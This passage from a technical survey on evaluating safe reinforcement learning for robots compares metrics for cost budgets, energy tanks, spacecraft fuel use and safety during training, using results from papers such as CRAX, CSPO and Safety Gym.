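| CarGoal1, excess penalised | 26.2 (1.5) | 30.1 (2.2) | 32.2 (6.4) | 33.3 (11.0) |
| Humanoid, excess penalised | 6,256 (0.0) | 6,334 (0.4) | 6,350 (2.5) | 6,362 (4.5) |
| Ant, excess penalised | 3,290 (0.9) | 3,285 (5.7) | 3,239 (15.7) | 3,089 (24.8) |
| Swimmer, excess penalised | 157.5 (0.0) | 162.6 (3.9) | 165.4 (14.1) | 169.4 (24.1) |
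| Swimmer, average limited | −11.2 (0.5) | 3.5 (1.3) | 1.6 (2.8) | 9.2 (6.5) |

On CarGoal1, both cost and return rise with the budget, so the constraint is active and the low utilisation reflects caution. Some caution is unavoidable because costs vary from run to run, and the mean must be well below the budget for few runs to exceed it. The first 5 units of budget add 3.9 to the return, the next 10 add 2.1, and the last 10 add 1.1. A budget of 5 or 15 might therefore be reasonable for this robot.

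The humanoid uses at most 18% of its budget, and its return changes by less than the measurement uncertainty of about ±200 points. The constraint is nearly inactive for this controller, which can do the task almost as well with a budget of zero. Its staying within a budget of 25 is therefore weak evidence that it would respect a limit that made the task harder.

The results for Ant show that high utilisation is not an achievement either. The controller uses nearly all of its cost budget without increasing its return. The return even appears to fall, although the uncertainty is too large to be sure.

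The last row shows a failed task. The swimming robot's return stays near zero at every budget, while another controller scores between 157 and 169 on the same task. Utilisation alone would not reveal this failure, because at a budget of 25 the failed controller has a mean cost of 6.5, close to the 6.0 of a simpler controller in the same paper that achieves a return of 167.9. A low return in a sweep is therefore informative only when compared with a return known to be achievable on the same task.

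If a controller has a single budget built in, the evaluator has to train a new one for each budget in the sweep, so the results also include random differences between training runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained separate humanoid controllers for budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25. The controllers' mean costs were 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.0, which showed no clear relationship to the budgets.

### Separate budgets for separate harms

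A single cost often combines several kinds of unsafe behaviour. On CarGoal2, a harder version of the driving task, the robot incurs costs for entering hazard areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a controller with a separate budget for each and tested it with different combinations.

| Budgets (hazards, contact, vase velocity) | Return | Total cost | Hazards | Vase contact | Vase velocity |
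|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 4.30 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 3.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |

The total costs of 7.40 and 7.53 are practically equal, but they stand for opposite behaviour. With a budget for hazards, about three quarters of the cost comes from hazard areas. With a budget for vase velocity, more than 60% comes from moving vases. (The parts add up to slightly more than the total, probably because some steps involve several kinds of cost.)

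The total can also hide a violated budget. In the row with budgets of 0, 0 and 25, the controller exceeded both zero budgets, with a hazard cost of 2.36, yet its total of 7.53 was well below the usual limit of 25 because it used only 21% of its vase-velocity budget. Reporting the excess cost for each budget would reveal the violations.

Splitting the budget can also help the controller. With a budget of 15 for each kind of cost, it reached a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The version with a single total budget of 25 had a lower return (12.5) and a higher cost (17.2).

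### When in the run the controller spends its budget

Two controllers can use the same share of a cost budget at different times. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, one might incur a cost of 1 every 40 steps and another might incur all 25 in the first 25 steps. Both have a utilisation of 100% and an excess of zero. Pacing is how the cost accumulates over the run, and the simplest way to show it is to plot cumulative cost against time.

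On tasks with a speed limit, Moghimi and Ávila Pires saw their robots run too fast at the start, use up the budget quickly and then slow down to a safe speed. They suspect that the abrupt change makes the robots less stable, which could explain why a larger budget did not help on Ant.

Tomashevskiy builds a safety filter around pacing. If C_t is the cost so far and T the number of steps in the run, the allowance for the next step is

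remaining budget / remaining steps = (d − C_t) / (T − t).

A controller that never uses more than the allowance at any step cannot exceed the budget, because each step uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget. At the start of a 1,000-step run with a budget of 25, the allowance is 0.025. If the controller has used 5 by the halfway point, the allowance rises to 20/500 = 0.04. If it has used 24, the allowance drops to 0.002. Tomashevskiy lowers the allowance further in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

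The allowance is a convenient summary of how much room a run has left, but it has two weaknesses. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, an allowance of 0.025 rules them all out, so the allowance can guide actions only when costs are graded, as in Tomashevskiy's driving tasks, where cost rises as other vehicles get closer. The allowance also grows when a controller incurs less cost per step than it allows, so a controller with 20 units and 20 steps left can behave unsafely at every remaining step without exceeding its budget. To detect such bursts, the evaluator can report the highest cost in any short window, such as 50 consecutive steps, alongside the total for the run.

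The way cost is spread across episodes matters too. In the tests by Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, the cost of Safe AD and A-Lag on both running tasks dropped sharply after the first of ten episodes, once the robot had found the speed limit. The ten-episode average therefore understates the cost the first time someone switches the robot on.

An equal share per step is also a poor guide when large costs lie ahead. Suppose a robot has 10 units left, and the only route to its goal leads through a passage that costs at least 15. Its total so far is within budget, but it can no longer reach the goal without exceeding it. Brahmanage and Kumar handle this by estimating the smallest expected future cost from each state and allowing only actions for which that cost fits the remaining budget. The remaining budget minus this estimate plays the same role for a budget as the reachability value does for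 clearance. When it turns negative, an overrun is expected whatever the robot does next, and this may happen long before the total passes d.

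## Measuring use of an energy budget

The metrics for cost budgets also work for energy. In the worked example, controllers A and B had a limit of 100 J per run and used 76 J and 97 J on average, so their mean utilisations are 76% and 97%. But A used 140 J in its fifth run, so its expected excess is 40/5 = 8 J, while B never exceeded the limit and has an expected excess of zero. Unlike the costs in the previous section, energy can flow back to where it came from, and a sudden release can be dangerous even when the total is small.

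### Why energy needs a limit

Batteries and fuel tanks are finite. A drone with an empty battery falls, and a spacecraft without fuel can no longer steer.

Robots that touch things need an energy limit for a different reason. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) explains that when something blocks a robot that is following a path, the controller reacts to reduce the error, and the energy this generates can grow without bound.

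A controller can add energy even while the robot stands still. Many robot arms behave as if a spring connected the hand to its target, and a learned controller may set the stiffness K of this virtual spring. A spring stretched by x stores Kx²/2. At a stretch of 3 cm, the spring stores 0.135 J if its stiffness is 300 N/m and 0.45 J if it is 1,000 N/m, so raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m adds 0.315 J. *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) shows that such increases can make a system lose its passivity. A system is passive if the energy it has given out never exceeds the energy it held at the start plus the energy it has received. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, such as a wall, even if its designers have no model of that object.

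### How an energy tank works

An energy tank is a bookkeeping variable that tracks how much energy the controller may still put into the robot. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, trace it to a 2006 paper on remotely operated robots. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, the designer sets the initial level.
2. At each control step, the algorithm multiplies each motor's torque by the angle its joint turns. A positive total is energy going into the robot, and the algorithm subtracts it from the level.
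3. A negative total means that energy is flowing back, for example during braking. Some designs refill the tank with it, up to a maximum level, and others ignore it.
4. If the level would fall below a lower limit, the algorithm blocks or changes the action.
5. If energy would leave faster than a flow limit allows, the algorithm scales the action down.

The basic tank does not limit the rate of energy flow. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that, without refilling, the tank's initial level caps the total energy the controller can deliver over a run. If the tank is refilled, the controller can use the same energy many times.

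### Net use, gross use and reserve

Suppose a tank starts at 12 J and has a lower limit of 2 J, which leaves a usable budget of 10 J. The robot speeds up and brakes twice.

| Second | Energy out (J) | Energy returned (J) | Level afterwards (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Five metrics summarise this run. The peak power assumes a steady flow within each second.

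| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net use | energy out minus energy returned | 3 J |
| Gross use | all energy out | 15 J |
| Peak power | highest rate of outflow | 8 W |
| Lowest level | smallest level during the run | 3 J |
| Reserve at the end | final level minus the lower limit | 7 J |

Net use is 30% of the budget, but gross use is 150%. The tank also came within 1 J of its lower limit in the third second, even though the final reserve looks comfortable.

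Net energy use is the right measure for a battery only if the hardware recovers braking energy. According to *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026), the motors of current four-legged robots typically dissipate this energy, so the paper counts only positive work. For contact with people, gross use and peak power matter more, because energy that flows back later does not undo the effect of a push.

Papers on walking and crawling robots measure energy use differently. *VOCALoco* (2025) adds up signed power, so braking cancels out some of the energy used. *Locomotion of an Elastic Snake Robot via Natural Dynamics* (2026) adds up absolute values and acknowledges that this overestimates the energy required. For the run above, the signed sum is 3 J, the positive work is 15 J and the absolute sum is 27 J. A report that gives positive and negative work separately lets readers compute all three, and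 can also help explain why energy use changed. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk the same distance with 6.8% to 15.2% less mechanical energy, and traced the saving to lower positive work.

All of these measures leave out heat. A robot arm holding a heavy box in place does no mechanical work, but its motors drain the battery. If the limit comes from a battery, the evaluator should measure electrical power at the battery.

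### Setting the budget from test runs

Setting the tank's initial energy level very high makes the robot formally passive but gives almost no protection. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) proposed basing the level on measurements. They ran a trained door-opening controller on a simulated robot arm for 100 episodes without a tank, then set the initial level to the highest energy use in any episode. Their tank did not refill.

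Zanella and colleagues then pushed on the robot with an outside force. The controller could keep using energy without a tank, but stopped at the budget when it had one. An operator can therefore treat an empty tank as a sign that a run has departed from normal. They chose a force large enough to empty the tank, so the experiment does not show how well the method detects smaller disturbances.

A budget set at the highest energy use in 100 test runs is tight. If later runs resemble the test runs, each has about a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the budget, and there is an even chance that at least one of the next 100 will. This method also gives a wasteful controller a larger budget. A utilisation of 100% means that a run used as much energy as the controller's highest-energy test run, which may be more or less than is safe.

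In a second experiment, Zanella and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, some without a tank and some with a tank filled according to the same rule. Both ended with the same position error, but those trained with the tank used less energy. During training, the controllers without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy.

### Why a limit on the total is not enough

Suppose a tank holds 6 J and the controller moves a 5 kg arm. If all the energy goes into the arm's motion at once, the arm reaches √(2 × 6/5) ≈ 1.5 m/s. With a flow limit of 0.5 W, total use is still 6 J, but the tank needs at least 12 seconds to release it, so friction can absorb some of the energy and a person has time to move away.

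Califano and colleagues describe this danger in the basic tank, and add that a high initial level or refilling can make it worse. They conclude that passivity does not guarantee safety. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) argues that a limit on the total does not even ensure passivity without a flow limit. Under the definition above, a sudden release can still be passive, so Califano and colleagues' version is easier to defend. Under either version, an evaluator must report peak power alongside the total.

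Mühlbauer and colleagues avoid the problem by not storing returned energy. Their method lets the stiffness rise only as fast as the energy available at that moment allows, so the controller accumulates no energy that it could release later.

A limit on power also needs checking at the point of contact. In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm with both an energy limit and a power limit slid a tool through a maze. The overload ratio, the share of time that power exceeds its limit, was 2.3% for a controller that plans whole movements and 3.1% for one that chooses each step separately, even though the limits were active for both. Power probably exceeded the limit because the protective layer calculates power from the commanded force, while the overload ratio uses the force measured at the wrist.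 The controllers' success rates differed much more, at 89% and 60%. Like a step violation rate, the overload ratio does not show how far power went over the limit, so it should be reported with the maximum power.

### Tank size and flow limits in a maze

Zhang and colleagues also studied a maze that a simulated robot arm had to explore by touch. At each step, the controller chose a movement and two stiffness values. All controllers trained under a 40 N limit on contact force, and some also had a tank or a flow limit. Any violation ended the training run.

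The first test used the same limits as training. Each row of the table covers 300 runs, 100 for each of three training seeds.

| Energy limits | Force violations | Tank violations | Flow violations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tank of 4 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Tank of 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Tank of 8, flow limit of 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 62% |

Most of the zeros for energy violations are uninformative because the controllers in the first row had no energy limits to break, and those in the next two rows had no flow limit. The tank violations also refer to different tank sizes, so 26 and 0 do not show that one controller used more energy than the other.

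The last row shows why a violation count should be reported with a success rate. These controllers failed in 114 runs but had only 7 violations, so at least 107 runs ended with neither a violation nor a success. The success rate averaged 62% across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is possible only if one of the three controllers succeeded in at most about 20% of its runs. The low average therefore reflects at least one very poor training result and need not mean that every controller trained with a flow limit struggles.

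In a second test, Zhang and colleagues gave all controllers the same limits, an energy tank of 6 and a flow limit of −0.5 (negative flow is energy leaving the tank). They ran the controllers with and without a passivity filter. This safety filter enforces the limits by stopping changes in stiffness when the tank reaches its lower limit and scaling down the motor torques when energy leaves too fast.

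Without the filter, the controllers trained with no energy limits did worst because they consistently broke the flow limit, although they had succeeded in every run of the first test. With the filter, they succeeded in every run, as did those trained with a tank alone. Some of this improvement probably comes from the scoring. If breaking an energy limit fails a run, a filter that prevents this raises the success rate even if the robot moves no better.

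With the filter on, no controller could break an energy limit, so violation counts no longer distinguished the controllers, but the tank level did. Averaged over 300 runs, the controllers trained without energy limits drained the tank fastest, and those trained with a tank of 4 drained it slowest. The order was the same on a real robot arm. An evaluator can summarize the tank level as a single number, such as the time until half the tank is gone or the level when the robot reaches the exit. The controllers that drained the tank faster succeeded in this maze, but would be more likely to run out of energy in a longer one.

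For the trials on the real arm, Zhang and colleagues picked the best controller from each type of training with energy limits. These controllers all finished without breaking a force or energy limit, while a controller trained without energy limits failed at a turn. Because the best controllers were picked, the trials show what the training method can achieve, but not how often.

Anyone who reuses the flow limit should check whether it applies per second or per control step. The paper's formula adds the flow directly to the tank level, which would make the flow an amount per step.

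### Fuel budgets in orbit

Engineers often express a spacecraft's fuel budget as a total change in velocity (Δv), because this figure does not depend on the craft's mass. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Carer and Abdin (2026) simulated a spacecraft that photographs a satellite from a series of viewpoints 50 m away. The spacecraft may use up to 0.5 m/s per manoeuvre and 20 m/s in total, and must stay at least 30 m from the satellite's centre.

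Fuel use is the sum of the sizes of all velocity changes, so slowing down uses up budget just as speeding up does. A craft that accelerates by 0.5 m/s and then brakes by 0.5 m/s has used 1 m/s of its budget, but a net measure would wrongly show that it had used nothing.

The table shows averages over 1,000 missions for each planner, trained or hand-written. Coverage is the share of the observable surface that the craft photographed, and the last column gives the share of transfers between viewpoints that came too close.

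| Planner | Fuel (m/s) | Utilisation | Coverage | Transfers too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ignores the 30 m limit | 8.6 | 43% | 97.9% | 34.6% |
| Greedy, keeps a 5 m margin | 9.2 | 46% | 98.2% | 1.1% |
| Learned, risk limit of 2% | 11.5 | 58% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Learned, risk limit of 20% | 15.4 | 77% | 98.3% | 13.3% |
| Random | 18.0 | 90% | 70.3% | 33.3% |

The planner that used the least fuel also came too close most often. The learned planners, however, used less fuel under the stricter risk limit. Fuel use therefore does not indicate collision risk in this task, and an evaluator has to report the two separately.

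None of the planners could plan to use more fuel than remained, because the software removed every manoeuvre that would do so. But many of the random planner's missions probably failed for lack of fuel, which its 90% figure doesn't show. Missions could end early only if the craft had seen everything or had no permitted manoeuvre left, and on average the random planner made 37 of a possible 50 transfers and left 30% of the surface unseen. The share of missions that ended for lack of fuel would show this problem directly.

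### Timing and progress

Energy spent early in a run can have different consequences from energy spent late. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) explains that a drone's available thrust falls as its battery drains, and drops further under heavy load, so a sharp turn that is possible at the start of a flight may be harder near the end. On a 38-gram drone, a controller that received the battery voltage finished 20 laps in 4.5% less time than one with the same thrust limit but no voltage reading. An evaluator should therefore test the hardest manoeuvres on a low battery as well as a full one.

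Utilisation also doesn't measure how much the robot achieved. For robots that travel, the usual remedy is the cost of transport, which is energy divided by the product of weight and distance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports 0.326 for skating and 0.665 for walking at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. But below 0.5 m/s, walking used less energy, and the skating robot struggled to turn quickly on the spot. Comparing these ratios is fair only for the same task at the same speed.

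Progress per joule can also rise without the controller becoming more efficient. *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient UAV-ISAC in Post-Disaster Search-and-Rescue Operations* (2026) tested a drone controller under shrinking energy budgets. The drone transmitted 0.72 megabits per joule with the full budget and about 0.53 with 71% of it, but the figure appeared to recover at the tightest budget. The paper attributes part of the recovery to runs that ended early because they ran out of energy, so the successful runs were mostly efficient flights. To avoid this effect, an evaluator can divide the total progress of all runs, including failed ones, by the total energy they used.

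### Whether enough remains to finish safely

A drone can complete its task within budget and still be unable to get home. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) counts such a mission as a failure even if the drones have finished every task. It estimates the energy for the return flight as

distance to base × flight power / speed.

The evaluator should subtract the energy needed for a safe finish from the energy left, and record the lowest value during the run. For example, a drone that is 300 m from base and flies at 10 m/s with a power of 150 W needs 4,500 J to return. If it has 4,000 J left, it is too late to turn back, although the battery is not empty. Wind or a detour can increase the energy needed, so that estimate needs a margin.

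The average energy left on arrival can hide failed flights. *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026) scores a planned flight by the energy it has left on arrival, or zero if the flight becomes infeasible. Nine flights that arrive with 100 J and one that fails average 90 J, the same as ten flights that each arrive with 90 J. The evaluator also needs the share of flights that fail.

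Suppose the robot in the worked example needs 5 J after each run to drive clear of the obstacles and park. Controller A had between 35 J and 45 J left in its first four runs and exceeded its budget in the fifth, so it could park safely four times out of five. Controller B never exceeded its budget, but it had 5, 2, 4, 1 and 3 J left, so it could park safely only once.

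## Judging safety while the controller is still learning

The metrics so far mostly describe a finished controller. During training, a reinforcement learning algorithm produces many earlier versions of the controller, and each one has to act so that the algorithm can learn from the result. Training may therefore be unsafe even if the final controller is safe. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk forward while keeping its cost for speeding within a budget of 25 per episode. They measured safety during training for four methods. All four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training.

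### When the training run matters

A fall damages a real robot as much during training as afterwards. Ray and colleagues expected more systems to train directly in the real world, because good simulators of people and complex systems are hard to build. They recommend measuring safety over everything the controller does during training. Separate test episodes are not enough, because algorithms often switch off the random exploration that may produce the dangerous actions.

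Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so an evaluator who only has to approve the finished controller can ignore a simulated training run and test the controller itself. Simulation can also save time. The humanoid trained for 500 million steps of 0.015 seconds each, which would take a real robot 87 days of non-stop walking. At its top speed, the simulator runs that many steps in about 25 minutes.

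Even when a controller is trained in simulation, training metrics are useful if the same method will be used on hardware or the controller will keep learning in operation. They also matter if the cost swings from one update to the next, because the safety of the final controller then depends on when training stopped. If a robot learns first in simulation and then on hardware, the evaluator should report the hardware phase separately, starting from its first step.

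### Five training metrics

Training usually proceeds in epochs. In each epoch, the algorithm collects a batch of episodes and updates the controller. Let C_k be the average cost per episode in epoch k, J_k the average total reward, d the budget and K the number of epochs.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cost rate | total cost in training ÷ total steps in training |
| Cumulative overshoot | average of max(0, C_k − d) over all epochs ÷ d |
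| Share of epochs above the limit | epochs with C_k > d ÷ K |
| Time to safety | e − s, where s is the first epoch above the limit and e the first one back within it |
| Reward kept during recovery | J after the recovery ÷ J before the violation |

Cumulative overshoot applies the excess cost from the section on cost budgets to epoch averages. A value of 0.5 means that, on average, the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget. Tomilin and colleagues average over training steps, which gives the same result if all epochs have the same length. The last three metrics come from *CSPO*. None of the five metrics measures streaks of unsafe steps within an episode, which EMCC is designed to measure.

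The next table applies four of the metrics to invented training runs. Each run has 100 epochs, episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25.

| Average cost per episode | Cost rate | Cumulative overshoot | Epochs above the limit | Mean time to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every epoch | 0.025 | 0 | 0% | no violation |
| 50 and 0 in turn | 0.025 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 epoch |
| 50 for 50 epochs, then 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 50% | 50 epochs |
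| 250 for 10 epochs, then 0 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 10% | 10 epochs |

All four training runs have the same cost rate. Of the three that exceed the limit, the run that starts at 250 spends the fewest epochs above it but has the largest overshoot. The alternating run ends with a controller whose cost is 0, but stopping one epoch earlier would have left it with one whose cost is 50.

### The argument for cost rate

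Ray and colleagues chose cost rate as the training metric for Safety Gym, the set of simulated navigation tasks they released in 2019, and called the choice "potentially controversial". They give several arguments for it:

- A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened per step.
- Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths.
- It counts all costs, including those within the budget. Equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, so they see no reason to leave some of it out.
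- It is easy to compare with the budget. The average training episode met the budget if the cost rate times the average episode length is at most d. In the invented examples, 0.025 × 1,000 = 25.

They also concede that the cost rate has two weaknesses. A training run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly worse. A very long run can also average out a bad start. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 50,000 in its first million steps and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.05 after one million steps and 0.005 after ten million, but the damage is the same. Cumulative overshoot shares this second weakness because it also divides by the length of training. On hardware, the evaluator should therefore report the total cost and the total excess as well.

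Whether to count costs within the budget depends on what the budget represents. If each unit of cost is a broken vase, every unit matters and cost rate is the better metric. If the budget marks the level below which a motor suffers no harm, the metric should count only cost above the budget.

Measuring safety at the end of training can give a very different impression of a method from measuring it over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues compared constrained methods with plain PPO, which ignores safety costs, on 18 Safety Gym tasks. One constrained method, PPO-Lag, is PPO with a multiplier that adjusts the penalty for unsafe behaviour. At the end of training, its average excess over the cost budget was 2.6% of plain PPO's, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of plain PPO's. Part of the difference arises because the cost rate includes costs that the budget allows,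 and part may come from violations early in training.

### How violations cancel out

In the alternating example, the costs average exactly 25, yet half of the epochs break the limit of 25. An average hides this because it lets savings in one epoch pay for violations in another. Two ways of adding up the same differences show the effect:

signed sum = Σ (C_k − d)

sum of positive parts = Σ max(0, C_k − d)

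The differences between cost and budget alternate between +25 and −25. Over 100 epochs, the signed sum is 0 and the positive parts sum to 50 × 25 = 1,250. If the epochs are equally long, comparing the cost rate with the budget is equivalent to checking the signed sum. Cumulative overshoot uses only the positive parts.

The same cancellation happens inside many training algorithms and can cause the swings. As *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* explains, the multiplier in a standard Lagrangian method such as PPO-Lag is in effect a running sum of past signed violations. Epochs below the cost limit lower the multiplier, which weakens the penalty and can make the controller less safe. New violations then have to build up before the penalty is strong enough again. By then the cost may be far over the limit, and the penalty may go on to become too strong.

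Low-cost episodes can still cancel out high-cost ones within an epoch if the positive part is taken after averaging. Suppose the limit is 25, and half of an epoch's episodes cost 0 while the other half cost 50. C_k is then 25, so the epoch has no overshoot, but calculating the excess for each episode first gives an average of 12.5. Anyone evaluating training on hardware should therefore log the cost of every episode and calculate the excess before averaging.

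### Why a guarantee on the average does not cover one controller

Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, prove a typical guarantee on average cost. Their controller is a diffusion policy, which produces each action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. During training, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is larger when the controller is likely to incur a cost soon. (Simsir and colleagues call this estimate reachability, but unlike the reachability value for clearance, it describes the current controller and not the best possible one.) A multiplier λ scales the penalty. After each update, with Ĵ as the average cost of recent episodes,

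λ ← λ + η(Ĵ − d)/d,

where η is a step size. The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a maximum λ_max. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Each update changes λ by η(Ĵ − d)/d, or by more if λ would otherwise fall below zero.
2. After N updates, λ has therefore risen by at least the sum of these terms.
3. It can't have risen by more than λ_max − λ₀, where λ₀ is its starting value.
4. Rearranging gives: average of Ĵ ≤ d + d(λ_max − λ₀)/(ηN).

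The proof assumes that the maximum never truncates an update. The last term shrinks as N grows, so the long-run average of Ĵ cannot stay above the budget.

For example, suppose d is 25, λ_max − λ₀ is 10 and η is 0.1. After 100 updates, the bound is 50, so every controller up to that point could have had a cost of twice the budget. After 10,000 updates, the bound is 25.25, and controllers whose costs alternate between 0 and 50 would meet it. The last controller, the one people will use, could be one of those with a cost of 50.

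Simsir and colleagues state that the result does not imply that any single policy or episode meets the budget, and that temporary violations can still occur. The bound is a signed sum in another form, so it has the same weakness as cost rate. It does rule out a sustained average overrun, which is useful but much weaker than a guarantee of safety during training.

### Choosing controllers without cancellation

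Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, designed an algorithm around the sum of positive parts. It solves a simpler learning problem, in which a supervisor picks one of several ready-made controllers before each episode and gradually learns which one suits which conditions. Earlier methods guarantee only that the signed sum stays small. Pandit and colleagues show that violations can still accumulate under that guarantee, using a cost that alternates between ε above and ε below the budget. The signed sum never exceeds ε, but the positive parts add up to εT/2 over T rounds.

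In each round, the algorithm estimates the cost of its preferred choice. If the estimate is within the budget, it gives cost no weight. Otherwise, it uses the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the budget, up to a fixed maximum. Unused budget does not carry forward, so low costs in earlier rounds have no direct effect on this weight.

Pandit and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, it chose among six controllers for a drone that had to climb to a height of 1 m and could overshoot it by up to 1.75 cm on average. In the other, it chose among eight thermostat schedules for a building with a daily limit on discomfort. The sum of positive parts was 6 to 9 times lower than for two methods that use signed sums. On the drone task, those methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle and accumulated more than half of their total violation before settling.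 The new algorithm settled within 1,000 episodes.

The measure still averages over the conditions within a round. If the chosen controllers overshoot by 0 cm with a light load and 3.5 cm with a heavy one, and both loads are equally common, the average is 1.75 cm and the round counts as safe. A second version of the algorithm applies the budget to each set of conditions separately. It requires a safe choice for every set, which in practice usually means a known fallback controller.

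### Learning speed and overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed and cumulative overshoot for four methods on the easiest version of eight tasks, with ten seeds each. Their measure of learning speed, reward efficiency, is the average reward over all of training divided by the best final reward that any of the constrained methods reached on the task.

P3O, which increases its penalty whenever the cost is over budget, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. Its mean reward efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID, whose multiplier also responds to the current violation and its rate of change. But P3O had the highest overshoot on five of the six tasks on which any method exceeded the budget.

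The walking humanoid with the speed limit is the most extreme case.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost (budget 25) | Over budget during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | yes, by more than the whole budget on average |
| PPO-Lag | 2,443 | 12.0 | yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | yes, but less than PPO-Lag |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | no |

P3O exceeded the cost budget by an average of more than 25 per episode over at least 250,000 training episodes, which adds up to more than 6 million units of cost above the budget. A reader who saw only the final costs would miss this and conclude that all four methods are safe. The excess did not produce a better controller either, since P3O's final reward was well below that of the Lagrangian methods.

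FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the controller, never exceeded the budget, but it barely learned to walk. PPO-Lag and PPO-PID ended with similar results, but PPO-PID overshot the budget less on every task where either exceeded it. This is a reason to prefer PPO-PID for training on hardware, and the final results do not show it.

A controller can achieve high reward efficiency by violating the constraint. On the drone task, Pandit and colleagues found that the methods with signed sums seemed to perform better at first because they were exceeding the limit, which made the task easier. Part of P3O's lead in learning speed may have the same cause. If rewards are positive, an evaluator can check for this by recalculating reward efficiency with a reward of zero for every epoch above the limit.

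Rankings by training safety also depend on the set-up. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used software library for safe reinforcement learning, compares algorithms by their largest violation and by how often they stay below the limit. On its four tasks, P3O's costs fluctuated less than PPO-Lag's and exceeded the limit less often, the reverse of the result in CRAX. The penalty settings may explain the difference. In CRAX, P3O's penalty coefficient starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time, so it takes about 48 increases to reach 1. *CSPO*, which uses OmniSafe for its experiments, sets P3O's penalty factor to 20.

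OmniSafe also removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean before plotting the results. This makes a plot easier to read, but it can delete the extremes being compared. An evaluator should report the largest violation from the unfiltered data.

### Recovery after a violation in CSPO

The algorithm in *CSPO* adds a correction to the Lagrangian method whenever the cost is above the limit. The correction is gentler where a small change to the controller has a large effect on the cost, which should prevent overshooting. Each training run had 500 epochs of 20,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. The table shows averages over the seeds. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

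| Task | Algorithm | Violations | Time to safety (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | CSPO | 66 | 3.1 |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lag | 112 | 7.1 |
| Ant | CSPO | 123 | 5.2 |
| Ant | PPO-Lag | 122 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | CSPO | 40 | 8.2 |
| HalfCheetah | APPO | 84 | 3.2 |

The violations counted must be epochs above the limit, because 122 separate excursions of 14 epochs each would not fit into 500 epochs. On Ant, PPO-Lag therefore had about nine long excursions and CSPO about 24 short ones. CSPO recovered almost three times as fast but spent just as many epochs above the limit. The final costs, 24.5 for CSPO and 24.3 for PPO-Lag, don't distinguish the two methods either.

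Whether short excursions are better depends on the harm, as with small overruns. For collisions with people, the total matters, and CSPO has no visible advantage on this task. On PointGoal, CSPO is better on both measures. On HalfCheetah, APPO recovered faster than CSPO but was above the limit in twice as many epochs, so time to safety alone would favour APPO despite its additional violations.

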